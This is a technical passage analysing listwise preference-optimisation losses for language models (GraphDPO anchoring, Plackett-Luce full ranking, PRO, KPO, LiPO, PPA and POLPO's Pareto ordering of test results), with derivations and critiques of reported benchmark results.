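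When every candidate is wrong, only the anchor's loss remains. The equation reduces to $\lambda\,\ell_A$, but the code computes $\lambda\,\ell_A / \lambda = \ell_A$. The weight cancels in the code, so a starting value of 2.5 has the same effect on that prompt as 1.

The table shows the anchor's share of the total weight on a prompt at the beginning and end of the GSM8K schedule.

| Correct candidates | Equation, λ = 2.5 | Equation, λ = 1 | Code, λ = 2.5 | Code, λ = 1 |
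|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 71% | 50% | 71% | 50% |
| 4 | 71% | 50% | 38% | 20% |
| 7 | 71% | 50% | 26% | 12.5% |

In the code, the schedule affects only prompts for which the model already has a correct answer. On those prompts, a higher weight shifts the upward push from the model's own correct answers to the reference solution. It gives no extra emphasis to problems on which every attempt failed, where the model depends most on the anchor. Adding that emphasis would require weighting whole prompts as well as the losses within them.

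On APPS, the verifier returns the fraction of tests passed, so the weight cancels only if all the candidates pass the same fraction. If their results differ, the better candidates have their own losses even when none is fully correct.

The anchor also affects other prompts, because the code leaves silent prompts out of the batch average. In a batch of 32 with 14 silent prompts, each of the other 18 has a weight of 1/18. If the anchor makes all 32 usable, each has a weight of 1/32. The anchor therefore adds prompts to the average and reduces the relative influence of the prompts on which the model had mixed results.

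### Results with and without the anchor

Liu and colleagues tested GraphDPO on two models with about 4 billion parameters each. For mathematics, they used Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and for programming they used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They trained on 7,473 problems from GSM8K, 1,000 from MATH and 1,644 from APPS, with responses limited to 1,024, 2,000 and 7,000 tokens respectively. For the mathematics anchors, they placed the reference solution between the markers that the model uses for its own reasoning.

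The main experiments used K = 8, with the anchor as a ninth response. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over several training runs. MATH-500 is a set of 500 test problems from MATH.

| Test | Model before training | GraphDPO, no anchor | GraphDPO, anchor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.89 | 92.42 ± 0.33 | 92.75 ± 0.09 | +0.33 |
| MATH-500 | 32.80 | 87.40 ± 0.20 | 88.87 ± 0.61 | +1.47 |
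| APPS | 44.22 | 72.93 ± 0.72 | 73.76 ± 0.19 | +0.83 |

The anchor adds little compared with the total improvement from training. On GSM8K, it adds about four correct answers out of 1,319 test questions, which is no larger than the variation between runs. The gain on MATH-500 is clearer, at about seven questions out of 500. On APPS, the gain is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of the runs without an anchor.

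The anchor made a much larger difference on GSM8K when the model produced only two candidates per problem:

| K | No anchor | Anchor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.78 | 91.81 | +3.03 |
| 4 | 92.04 | 92.12 | +0.08 |
| 6 | 92.13 | 92.65 | +0.52 |
| 8 | 92.42 | 92.75 | +0.33 |

A gain of 3.03 points is about 40 test questions, far more than the usual variation at K = 8. Liu and colleagues conclude that anchoring is mainly useful with few candidates. This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the result for K = 2, and the paper elsewhere presents the same unanchored figures for K = 2 and K = 4 as single-seed results. Two candidates with an anchor almost matched the accuracy of four without one, so in this experiment one reference solution helped about as much as two additional samples.

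In a control experiment on GSM8K, Liu and colleagues added the same reference solutions to PRO, an older method that trains on a complete ranking of the responses. With the same seed and K = 8, PRO scored 88.7% without the solutions and 88.3% with them. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that GraphDPO's advantage over PRO comes from its loss and not from the reference solutions. GraphDPO was also well ahead of PRO when neither method used reference solutions, which shows this more directly.

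The control is weaker evidence about whether anchors are useful in general. A drop of 0.4 points is about five questions, and GraphDPO gained only 0.33 points from the anchor at K = 8. Testing PRO at K = 2, where the anchor helped GraphDPO most, would show whether the benefit depends on the loss.

### How far silent prompts explain the gains

If the anchor works by making all-wrong prompts usable, its benefit should increase with the number of such prompts. Liu and colleagues do not report that number for GSM8K, but the untrained model's test accuracy of 80.89% gives a rough estimate. The table compares the gains with the expected share of all-wrong prompts, first assuming that every problem is equally difficult and then using the Beta distribution above.

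| K | All wrong, equal difficulty | All wrong, varied difficulty | Gain from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7% | 11.4% | +3.03 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 6.6% | +0.08 |
| 6 | under 0.01% | 4.8% | +0.52 |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 3.8% | +0.33 |

Both estimates fit the broad pattern, in which the gain is largest at K = 2. The estimate that assumes equal difficulty better matches the sudden drop at K = 4, but that assumption is unrealistic. With varied difficulty, the share at K = 4 is still more than half the share at K = 2, yet the gain almost disappears. Single-seed results are too noisy to show which estimate is closer.

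The anchor also increases the average number of comparisons, and this effect too is proportionally larger when K is small. If all problems are equally difficult and accuracy is 81%, the increase is 124% at K = 2 and 18% at K = 8. The benefit at K = 2 could therefore come from more comparisons on problems the model sometimes solves, as well as from the all-wrong prompts. One could separate these two sources by adding the anchor only to all-wrong prompts in one run and only to mixed prompts in another.

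Both effects also weaken as the model improves. At 92% accuracy, about half of all prompts would have eight correct candidates even if all prompts were equally difficult, and the verified solution adds nothing to those prompts.

The number of all-wrong prompts predicts the size of the gain less well across datasets. For MATH at K = 8, the same two estimates put the share of all-wrong prompts between 4% and 37%. Both are at least as high as the corresponding estimates for GSM8K at K = 2, but the gain on MATH was only half as large.

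Liu and colleagues measured how often APPS problems yield no comparisons. When the untrained model wrote eight programs for each of 400 test problems, all eight passed the same fraction of tests on 53% of the problems. A verified solution adds no comparison when all eight programs pass every test, but the model's average score was 44%, so this can have happened on at most about 44% of the problems. Adding a verified solution would therefore have created comparisons for at least roughly 9% of prompts that had none, and perhaps for many more, yet accuracy rose by only 0.83 points.

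Training on reference solutions, which are usually short and complete, could also teach the model to finish within the length limits, even on problems whose mathematics it already knew. The untrained reasoning model scored only 32.8% on MATH-500, and some of its failures may have been answers that ran out of tokens.

Two experiments with GRPO tested more directly whether help is useful on prompts where all the model's attempts are wrong, and their results differed. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) compared three rules for when to give a model guidance during training: always, when fewer than 25% of its attempts were correct, and only when every attempt failed. Giving guidance only when every attempt failed worked best. This supports the idea that outside help is most useful where the model has no correct answer of its own, although the model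 still wrote the guided solutions itself.

In *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 11,068 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. Whenever all eight failed, they replaced one with a complete reference solution written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. They compared this with drawing eight more samples, and with their own method, ARG. In ARG, the model makes eight more attempts, some of which continue from the opening part of the reference solution. If none succeeds, ARG uses the complete reference solution.

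The tests contained 150 competition problems, with 12 attempts at each.

| Treatment of all-wrong groups | Problems solved at least once | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 64.0% | 38.4% |
| Insert the reference solution | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| Draw eight more samples | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| ARG | 67.3% | 41.1% |

Inserting the reference solution gave every all-wrong group a comparison, but average accuracy was ten points lower than with plain GRPO. Wang and colleagues report that only 7% to 8% of the 6,400 groups in each run were all-wrong, with 446 in the run with extra samples and 482 in the run with ARG.

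These are single training runs, and the variation between runs may be large. Drawing more samples also did worse than plain GRPO, even though it added only correct answers the model had written itself. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adding any correct answer is better than leaving a prompt with no training signal.

Wang and colleagues explain this mathematically. If the inserted answers are drawn from the model's own correct answers, the average update makes success more likely without favouring any particular solution. Inserting a fixed reference solution also pulls the model towards that solution and away from other correct ones, which can be harmful if the solution is very unlike what the model would write. ARG had to use the complete reference solution in 164 of its 482 all-wrong groups, but it still did better than plain GRPO.

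## What a complete ranking does to the wrong answers below the top

A pass-or-fail verifier does not order the three wrong answers in case one, but a reward model can rank them because it grades every response on a continuous scale. If it ranks B above C and C above D, and A is fixed at the top, the training signal is the complete order A, B, C, D.

The full-ranking loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that order under the Plackett-Luce model. If $s_k$ is the score of the answer at rank $k$, the loss is

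$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \ge i} e^{s_j}}$$

Search engine researchers have called this loss ListMLE since 2008. Rafailov and colleagues proposed it for language models alongside DPO but reported no experiments with it.

### The push at each rank

Let $q_i(k)$ be the probability that the model picks answer $k$ at position $i$, out of the answers still available there. The answer at rank $k$ is available at positions 1 to $k$, and each of those picks lowers its coefficient by $q_i(k)$. The pick at position $k$ also adds 1. The coefficient is therefore

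$$a_k = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i(k)$$

For the last answer, the final pick has probability 1, which cancels the leading 1 and leaves minus the sum over all the earlier positions.

With four equal scores, the pick probabilities are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and the coefficients are

$$a_A = 1 - \tfrac14 = 0.75, \qquad a_B = 1 - \tfrac14 - \tfrac13 = 0.42$$

$$a_C = 1 - \tfrac14 - \tfrac13 - \tfrac12 = -0.08, \qquad a_D = -\tfrac14 - \tfrac13 - \tfrac12 = -1.08$$

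Both losses give A a coefficient of 0.75, but the top-choice loss gives each wrong answer −0.25. The full-ranking loss instead pushes B up more than half as hard as it pushes up the correct answer, and it puts nearly all of the downward push on D.

The full-ranking loss is the sum of two losses. The first is the top-choice loss, which pushes B, C and D down by 0.25 each. The second is the full-ranking loss on B, C and D alone, with B in the place of the right answer. It pushes B up by 0.67, C up by 0.17 and D down by 0.83. B is therefore pushed up by 0.42 overall, even though it is wrong.

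The result depends on the scores. The table repeats the three sets of scores used earlier to compare the top-choice and pairwise losses.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Top choice | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Full ranking | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | Top choice | +0.39 | −0.22 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | Full ranking | +0.39 | +0.20 | +0.21 | −0.79 |
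| −3, 1, 0, 0 | Top choice | +0.99 | −0.57 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| −3, 1, 0, 0 | Full ranking | +0.99 | −0.15 | +0.08 | −0.92 |

The full-ranking loss pushes B down only when B's probabilities of being picked first and second add up to more than 1. This happens in the last row, where B scores far above the anchor, but the push is about a quarter as strong as under the top-choice loss. When training starts from a copy of the reference model, all scores are zero on the first step, so the full-ranking loss pushes the second-ranked answer up on every problem with at least three answers.

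Longer lists have more wrong answers with positive coefficients. With eight equal scores, the coefficients from first to last are

$$+0.88,\ +0.73,\ +0.57,\ +0.37,\ +0.12,\ -0.22,\ -0.72,\ -1.72$$

The loss pushes up the first five answers, four of which are wrong. For a list of length K, the coefficient at rank $k$ is

$$a_k = 1 - \Bigl(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{K-k+1}\Bigr) \approx 1 - \ln\frac{K}{K-k}$$

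The coefficient of the answer ranked $k$-th out of $K$ reaches zero when $K - k = K/e$, so the share of answers that the loss pushes up tends to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as the list gets longer. The downward push on the last answer grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of $K$. In a list of 100, its coefficient is −4.2, while no answer's coefficient can exceed +1.

### What happens to the probability of B

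Because all the answers share the same parameters, a small training step changes the log-probability of B in proportion to

$$\sum_j a_j \,(g_B \cdot g_j)$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of answer $j$'s log-probability with respect to the parameters. B's own coefficient supplies only one of the terms.

Suppose every gradient has length 1. If every pair of answers has the same overlap $\rho$ (the product $g_i \cdot g_j$), the sum is $(1-\rho)\,a_B$, because the coefficients add up to zero, and B becomes more probable under the full-ranking loss. But if B overlaps only with D, perhaps because both misread the question in the same way, the sum is $0.42 - 1.08\rho$, so B becomes less probable once $\rho$ exceeds 0.38.

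The top-choice loss can have the opposite problem. It gives B a coefficient of −0.25, but if B shares most of its text with A and overlaps with no other response, the push on A raises B once their overlap exceeds 1/3. So the sign of a coefficient does not determine whether a wrong answer becomes more or less probable. Still, the full-ranking loss directly favours some wrong answers by giving them positive coefficients, while the top-choice loss can raise them only as a side effect.

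### PRO, an early version for language models

In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (PRO), Song, Yu and colleagues (2023, published at a conference in 2024) trained language models with the full-ranking loss. They built the loss by comparing the best response with all the others, removing it, and repeating the comparison for the next best. PRO scores each response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model.

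PRO adds an ordinary likelihood term that raises the probability of the top answer alone. For a list of $K$ answers, the term's weight is $0.05(K-1)^2$, which is 0.45 for four answers and 2.45 for eight. If this term is also an average over tokens, it adds its weight to the top answer's coefficient. With four equal scores, A's coefficient then rises from 0.75 to 1.20, while B's stays at 0.42.

A second addition does affect B. Song and colleagues thought it unreasonable to penalise a slightly worse response as heavily as a much worse one, so they scale each comparison by the gap between the two responses' rewards. Suppose the scores are close to zero, A has a reward of 1, B has 0.2, and the other two wrong answers have 0.1 and 0. The first pick then pushes B down by 0.8 × 1/4 and the second pushes it up by 0.2 × 2/3, so B's coefficient falls from +0.42 without the scaling to about −0.07 with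 it.

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, on conversations with two responses ranked by people. They added a third response from another model, Alpaca or ChatGPT, and sorted each list with a reward model. A different reward model graded the results. They also removed parts of the method in turn:

| Training | Reward, lists with Alpaca | Reward, lists with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
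| Full method | 58.72 | 67.97 |
| First position only | 58.11 | 67.75 |
| No reward gaps | 58.40 | 68.40 |
| No likelihood term | 59.71 | 67.84 |
| Neither reward gaps nor likelihood term | 32.33 | 43.16 |

Keeping only the first position turns the ranking part of the loss into a top-choice loss. This lowered the reward by 0.6 points on one dataset and 0.2 on the other, and Song and colleagues concluded that the later positions help. The evidence is weak, because removing the reward gaps changed the results by similar amounts, raising them on one dataset and lowering them on the other. With three responses, the later positions also add only one comparison, between the second and third.

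The effect is much larger in the last row, where the model trained on the Alpaca lists with the ranking loss alone scored below untrained LLaMA's reward of 38.94. Rewards also fell sharply on lists of two, which have only one wrong answer, so the ranking of wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. A more likely cause is that the loss depends only on differences between scores, as in Pang and colleagues' experiment with plain DPO.

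The closest evidence from mathematics comes from GSM8K, where PRO is clearly less accurate than GraphDPO. Unlike PRO, GraphDPO leaves equally wrong answers unordered. The two methods also use different scores, however, so the order among wrong answers may account for only part of the gap.

### The case for ordering wrong answers

A full ranking gets more information from the same samples. A full ranking of eight answers gives 28 pairwise comparisons, whereas ranking one answer above the rest gives seven. A full ranking also provides a training signal when every answer fails verification.

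Ordering wrong answers could also help a model improve gradually. A model that never solves a problem might first learn to make better attempts, and might then produce some correct ones. In Yamashita and colleagues' test on small programs, training reached a high success rate when it ordered partly correct programs by the tests they passed, but never did when it ranked only fully correct programs above the rest.

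This argument requires the order to track closeness to a correct solution, because raising B is useful only if it makes the model more likely to find A. In case one, B doubles the April sales instead of halving them, but adds the two months together. C correctly finds that the girl sold 24 clips in May, but stops before adding the two months to get 72. A reward model that gives higher scores to complete-looking solutions might rank B above C, though C is arguably closer. It would also rank the plausible mistakes that Di and colleagues generated near the top.

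In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) built data that meets the condition. They started with an accurate, detailed description of a video and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, add one error at a time while keeping the earlier ones. Each caption in the chain therefore has more errors than the one above it. They generated 8,000 training chains from each of two video collections.

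They trained two models that take video and text as input, using three losses. DPO used only the top two captions, a loss called MPO compared the top caption with all the others, and the full-ranking loss used the order of all the captions. Claude then graded the trained models' captions. The table shows the grades for relevance, on a scale from one to ten.

| Model and test set | DPO | MPO | Full ranking |
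|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionLM-1B, MSR-VTT | 7.29 | 7.31 | 7.38 |
| PerceptionLM-1B, PE-Video | 7.57 | 7.57 | 7.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MSR-VTT | 7.12 | 7.11 | 7.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, PE-Video | 7.33 | 7.35 | 7.46 |

Full ranking was best in every row, but only by about 0.1 points, even though the order was correct by design. When people compared captions for 100 videos, they preferred full ranking's captions to MPO's 53% of the time, which could be due to chance. The gain also depended on training the part of the model that processes the video. With that part frozen, full ranking and DPO performed almost identically.

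Captions are also a favourable case because a description with one error is still mostly accurate, so a model loses little by writing it more often. A mathematics solution with one error usually fails. Blume and colleagues warn that this loss may make an undesirable response more probable, and they needed an additional likelihood term to stop the models' writing from breaking down.

### Stopping after the first ranks

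One remedy is to keep only the first $m$ picks of the Plackett-Luce model. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, developed this method, KPO, for recommendation and product search. They argue that users look only at the top results and that data on the order of the remaining items is unreliable. Setting $m$ to 1 gives the top-choice loss, and setting it to the list length gives the full-ranking loss.

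In the four-answer case, stopping after one pick gives B a coefficient of −0.25. Stopping after two gives the answers, in rank order, +0.75, +0.42, −0.58 and −0.58. D no longer takes nearly all the downward push, but B's coefficient is the same as under the full ranking. An answer's coefficient depends only on the picks up to its own rank, so dropping later picks doesn't change it. To remove the upward push on wrong answers, the loss must stop after the last correct one.

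KPO can choose a different $m$ for each prompt. It counts the items that the reference model assigns a value above a threshold, ranks that many, and leaves the others unordered. Training starts with the prompts that have the smallest $m$. If a verifier has found exactly one correct answer, the equivalent choice is $m = 1$.

Cai and colleagues measured how often each trained model put the right item first:

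| Loss | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice | 53.7% | 48.4% |
| Full ranking | 54.7% | 48.6% |
| KPO | 55.8% | 50.4% |

The MovieLens figures are again multiples of 1/95, so each step down that column is probably a difference of one test case. The Goodreads figures fit a test set of 601 cases, on which full ranking got one more right than top choice, and KPO got 12 more. KPO also changed the order of the training data, so its lead may not come from the truncated ranking alone. The results show almost no difference between top choice and full ranking.

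### Weighting comparisons by quality and rank

The full-ranking loss uses only the order of the answers, not how far apart they are in quality. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the loss treats quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. It also forces answers with equal labels into an order.

Their method, LiPO-λ, compares all pairs with the logistic loss used in DPO, but gives each pair the weight

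$$\Delta_{ij} = \bigl|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\bigr| \times \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\psi$ is an answer's quality label, between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is its current rank by the model's own scores. The first factor is small when two answers are about equally good. The second is largest near the top of the ranking. It is about five times as large for ranks 1 and 2 as for ranks 3 and 4.

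These weights come from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure of the quality of search results. Each item contributes a gain of $2^{\psi} - 1$, divided by $\log(1+\tau)$, so good items count for more when they rank high. The weight of a pair is how much DCG would change if the two answers swapped places.

In *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), Zhao, Wang and Yin trained directly on the measure, divided by its maximum possible value. They published the method in 2025 as *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (PPA). The measure changes only when two answers swap places, so it has no useful gradient. PPA replaces the sorting step with a smooth approximation in which every answer partly occupies every position. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) describes a similar method with a different approximate sort.

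When the scores are equal, PPA's coefficient for each answer is proportional to that answer's gain minus the average gain in the list, so PPA pushes B up only if B's gain is above average. GRPO likewise subtracts the average reward from each reward before dividing by the rewards' standard deviation.

The table applies these methods to case one with two sets of invented labels, both of which give A a label of 1. The ranks in LiPO-λ are undefined when scores are equal, so its rows assume tiny score differences that put the answers in the right order. Logarithms are base 2.

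| Loss | Labels of B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | any in this order | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| LiPO-λ | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | +0.67 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| LiPO-λ | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | +0.54 | +0.11 | −0.28 | −0.37 |
| PPA | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | +0.28 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| PPA | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | +0.15 | +0.11 | −0.12 | −0.14 |

When all the wrong answers have low labels, both methods push B down, but less than C or D, so they use the order without favouring a wrong answer. When the reward model rates B almost as highly as A, both methods push B up. A verifier could prevent this by capping the labels of all failed answers at a low value.

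Even with low labels, LiPO-λ pushes B up later in training. As A's lead grows, the comparison between A and B has less effect, and the comparisons of B with C and D outweigh it. If B, C and D have labels 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and equal scores, B's coefficient turns positive once A leads them by about 2.7, but it can't exceed 0.02.

Liu, Qin and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. A model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a larger reward model compared every pair to produce the labels. Another language model, PaLM 2, then judged how often the trained model's output was better than a reference text:

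| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Full ranking | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about one point either way, so LiPO-λ clearly leads on dialogue, but its lead on summaries is doubtful. Human raters, however, favoured it more strongly on summaries, choosing its summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for equally weighted pairs and 16% for full ranking.

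Full ranking did no better than equally weighted pairs on either task, which suggests that modelling the complete order jointly adds little. The experiment does not show whether ordering the lower responses helps, because every loss in the table used that order. Liu, Qin and colleagues also tested a softmax loss that did much worse, but it divided the target among all eight responses in proportion to their labels. This loss would match the top-choice loss only if one response had a positive label and the others had zero.

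In a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on lists of eight responses to general chat prompts, each response graded by a reward model. Comparing the best response with each of the other seven worked better than comparing it with the worst one alone. Adding all the comparisons among those seven brought no significant further improvement.

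## Ordering partly correct answers by the tests they pass

Unit tests can order the programs ranked below the anchor without a reward model. The verifier returns one result per test for each program, so the training method needs a rule for comparing two lists of results.

### Three ways to compare test results

The simplest rule only separates programs that pass every test from those that fail at least one, and ranks the former higher. A finer rule ranks programs by the share of tests they pass. Yamashita and colleagues use Pareto dominance in POLPO, which ranks one program above another only if the first passes every test the second passes and at least one more. If each program passes a test that the other fails, POLPO leaves them unordered.

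Their example has three programs, here called B, C and D, and three tests:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | pass | pass | fail | 2/3 |
| C | fail | fail | pass | 1/3 |
| D | pass | fail | fail | 1/3 |

Every program fails at least one test, so counting only full success gives no comparisons. Ranking by the share of tests passed puts B above C and D, which tie. Under Pareto dominance, B ranks above D because both pass test 1 but only B passes test 2. C can't be compared with B or D, because it fails test 1 but is the only program that passes test 3.

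Ranking by share gives every test equal weight, so the order depends on how the test set was put together. With nine near-copies of test 1 added, D would pass 10 of 12 tests and C only one. D would then rank well above C instead of tying with it, while the Pareto comparisons would stay the same.

The drawback of Pareto dominance is that it gives fewer comparisons, especially with many tests. If two programs each pass every test with probability 1/2, independently, one dominates the other 59% of the time with three tests but only 11% of the time with ten. Real test results are far from independent, since a program that passes the hard tests usually passes the easy ones too. In the coding experiments by Yamashita and colleagues, at most about 1% of groups had programs with differing results but none that dominated another.

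### Adding up the rankings that fit

POLPO's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that all the verified comparisons hold in a single Plackett-Luce ranking. That probability is a sum over every complete ranking $\sigma$ that respects the comparisons:

$$L_{\text{POLPO}} = -\log \sum_{\sigma} P(\sigma)$$

In the example, three of the six possible rankings put B above D: B, C, D; B, D, C; and C, B, D. Write $w$ for a program's exponentiated score and $W$ for $w_B + w_C + w_D$. The sum is

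$$\frac{w_B}{W}\cdot\frac{w_C}{w_C+w_D} \;+\; \frac{w_B}{W}\cdot\frac{w_D}{w_C+w_D} \;+\; \frac{w_C}{W}\cdot\frac{w_B}{w_B+w_D}$$

The first two terms add up to $w_B/W$. Taking this factor out of the whole sum gives

$$\frac{w_B}{W}\Bigl(1 + \frac{w_C}{w_B+w_D}\Bigr) = \frac{w_B}{W}\cdot\frac{W}{w_B+w_D} = \frac{w_B}{w_B+w_D}$$

C's score has cancelled, and what remains is the DPO loss for B and D. C's score coefficient is therefore zero.

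Statisticians used this sum before anyone applied it to language models. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) defines the probability of an incomplete ranking as the sum of the probabilities of the full rankings that extend it. In the paper's opening example, one of a group of friends choosing a restaurant ranks three restaurants but knows nothing about the fourth. The probability of that ranking is the same as if the fourth restaurant were not on the list. POLPO applies the same sum to comparisons that come from tests, with DPO scores in place of fixed parameters.

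Suppose that a verified solution, A, now joins the list. It passes every test, so it dominates B, C and D, and C is no longer without a comparison. A must come first and B must still come before D, which gives

$$P = \frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B+w_C+w_D} \times \frac{w_B}{w_B+w_D}$$

The table shows the coefficients for all three rules when the scores are equal, using POLPO's likelihood each time.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
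|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success only, no anchor | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tests, no anchor | – | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Pareto, no anchor | – | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Full success only, with anchor | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Share of tests, with anchor | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Pareto, with anchor | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

Ranking by share pushes C down as hard as it pushes D, even though C is the only one of the model's programs that passes test 3. With the anchor on the list, both finer rules still push B up, although B is wrong and a correct program is available. A full ranking has the same effect on wrong answers, but here B at least passes every test that D passes, and more.

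GraphDPO would produce the same two factors for this list if it used the Pareto order. It compares each answer with all the answers ranked strictly below it (its dominated set) and multiplies the resulting probabilities. GraphDPO and POLPO differ when one answer is below two others that have no order between them. For example, a program that passes only test 2 is below one that passes tests 1 and 2 and another that passes tests 2 and 3. GraphDPO compares the weakest program with each of the others separately, which gives a combined probability of 1/4 at equal scores. POLPO uses the probability that the weakest program comes last, which is 1/3. In the coding experiments, the two losses differed on about 80% to 90% of the groups that contained a comparison, mostly because of tied answers.

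### Computing the sum

Eight answers have 40,320 possible rankings and 16 have about 21 trillion, so listing them all soon becomes impossible. POLPO avoids this by working with the set of answers not yet ranked. Many different beginnings leave the same set $R$, and the probability of completing the ranking correctly from there depends only on $R$:

$$H(R) = \sum_{i} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in R} w_j}\, H(R \setminus \{i\}), \qquad H(\varnothing) = 1$$

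The outer sum covers only the answers in $R$ that no other answer in $R$ dominates, because only these can come next. In the three-program example, B or C can come first, but D cannot. If B comes first, C and D can follow in either order, so $H(\{C, D\}) = 1$. If C comes first, B must come before D, so $H(\{B, D\}) = w_B/(w_B+w_D)$. Weighting these two values by the probabilities of picking B and C first, then adding them, gives the same result as before.

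The program needs to compute each set only once, and there are at most $2^K$ sets, which is 256 for eight answers and 65,536 for 16. The amount of computation still roughly doubles with each extra answer. When every answer in one block dominates every answer in another, the program can treat the blocks separately. Yamashita and colleagues skipped any group that needed this calculation for a block of more than 16 answers.

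With eight answers per problem, the loss took 26 to 203 milliseconds longer per training update than GRPO's. Each update took about one to six minutes, so the extra time was at most 0.07% of the total, and with 16 answers it was at most 0.08%. GraphDPO's loss in principle needs less computation, an amount proportional to K when answers form layers by pass rate, but the saving hardly matters at these list sizes.

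### FizzBuzz

Yamashita and colleagues first compared the rules on a small artificial task based on FizzBuzz, a common programming exercise. In the standard version, the program prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the number for everything else. Each number from 1 to 60 was one test.

This experiment used a simple model, not a language model, to fill in three conditions of the form "if the number is divisible by *d*, print *v*", which the program checks in order. The divisor *d* could be any number from 2 to M, and *v* any of the three words. With M = 60, there are about 5.5 million possible programs, two of which are correct. Because the model was so simple, the researchers could calculate its exact probability of writing a correct program after every update.

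Each run sampled up to 512,000 programs in groups of eight. The table shows how many of five runs reached a success probability of 0.9.

| Divisors in the task | M | GRPO, full success | GRPO, share | POLPO, full success | POLPO, share | POLPO, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 60 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 7 | 60 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
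| 3 and 11 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

POLPO with Pareto comparisons succeeded every time, after about 82,000 to 100,000 programs on average. With M = 60, the methods that counted only full success never reached 0.9, probably because they had almost no correct programs to learn from. A set of 512,000 random programs would contain a correct one only about 17% of the time. With M = 15, the same number would contain about 14 correct ones, and both methods reached 0.9 in all five runs.

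Ranking by share of tests passed failed for a different reason. In the task with 3 and 11, 33 is the only tested number divisible by both. A program that checks for 3 and then 11 prints "Fizz" for 33 but gets the other 59 numbers right. A program that checks for 33 and then 3, with no useful third condition, gets 33 right but fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55, so it passes only 56 tests. The second program is one condition away from being correct, while the first would need its conditions rearranged. Ranking by share places the first program higher, but Pareto dominance leaves the two unordered.

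The measurements fit this explanation. After 153,600 programs, GRPO trained on the share of tests passed averaged 98.07%, or about 59 tests out of 60, but had only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. POLPO with Pareto comparisons had a 99.28% chance of getting it right.

This is strong evidence that Pareto comparisons can help, but the task suits them well. Each test isolates a single number, so the results show exactly which part of the program works. In a typical coding problem, one mistake can make most of the tests fail, and the results are then a poor measure of how close the program is to correct.

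### MBPP and APPS

MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. Yamashita and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 on 374 of the problems and tested them on 500 others. They added no reference solutions, so a fully correct program appeared in a group only if the model had written it. The table gives the percentage of the 500 problems on which the model's program passed all three tests, and the average percentage of tests passed. Figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs.

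| Training | 0.6B, all tests | 0.6B, average | 4B, all tests | 4B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.00 | 34.40 | 62.40 | 66.40 |
| GRPO, full success | 41.47 ± 0.95 | 46.96 ± 1.23 | 66.53 ± 0.31 | 71.49 ± 0.89 |
| GRPO, share | 42.47 ± 0.64 | 48.60 ± 0.50 | 66.60 ± 0.53 | 71.18 ± 0.69 |
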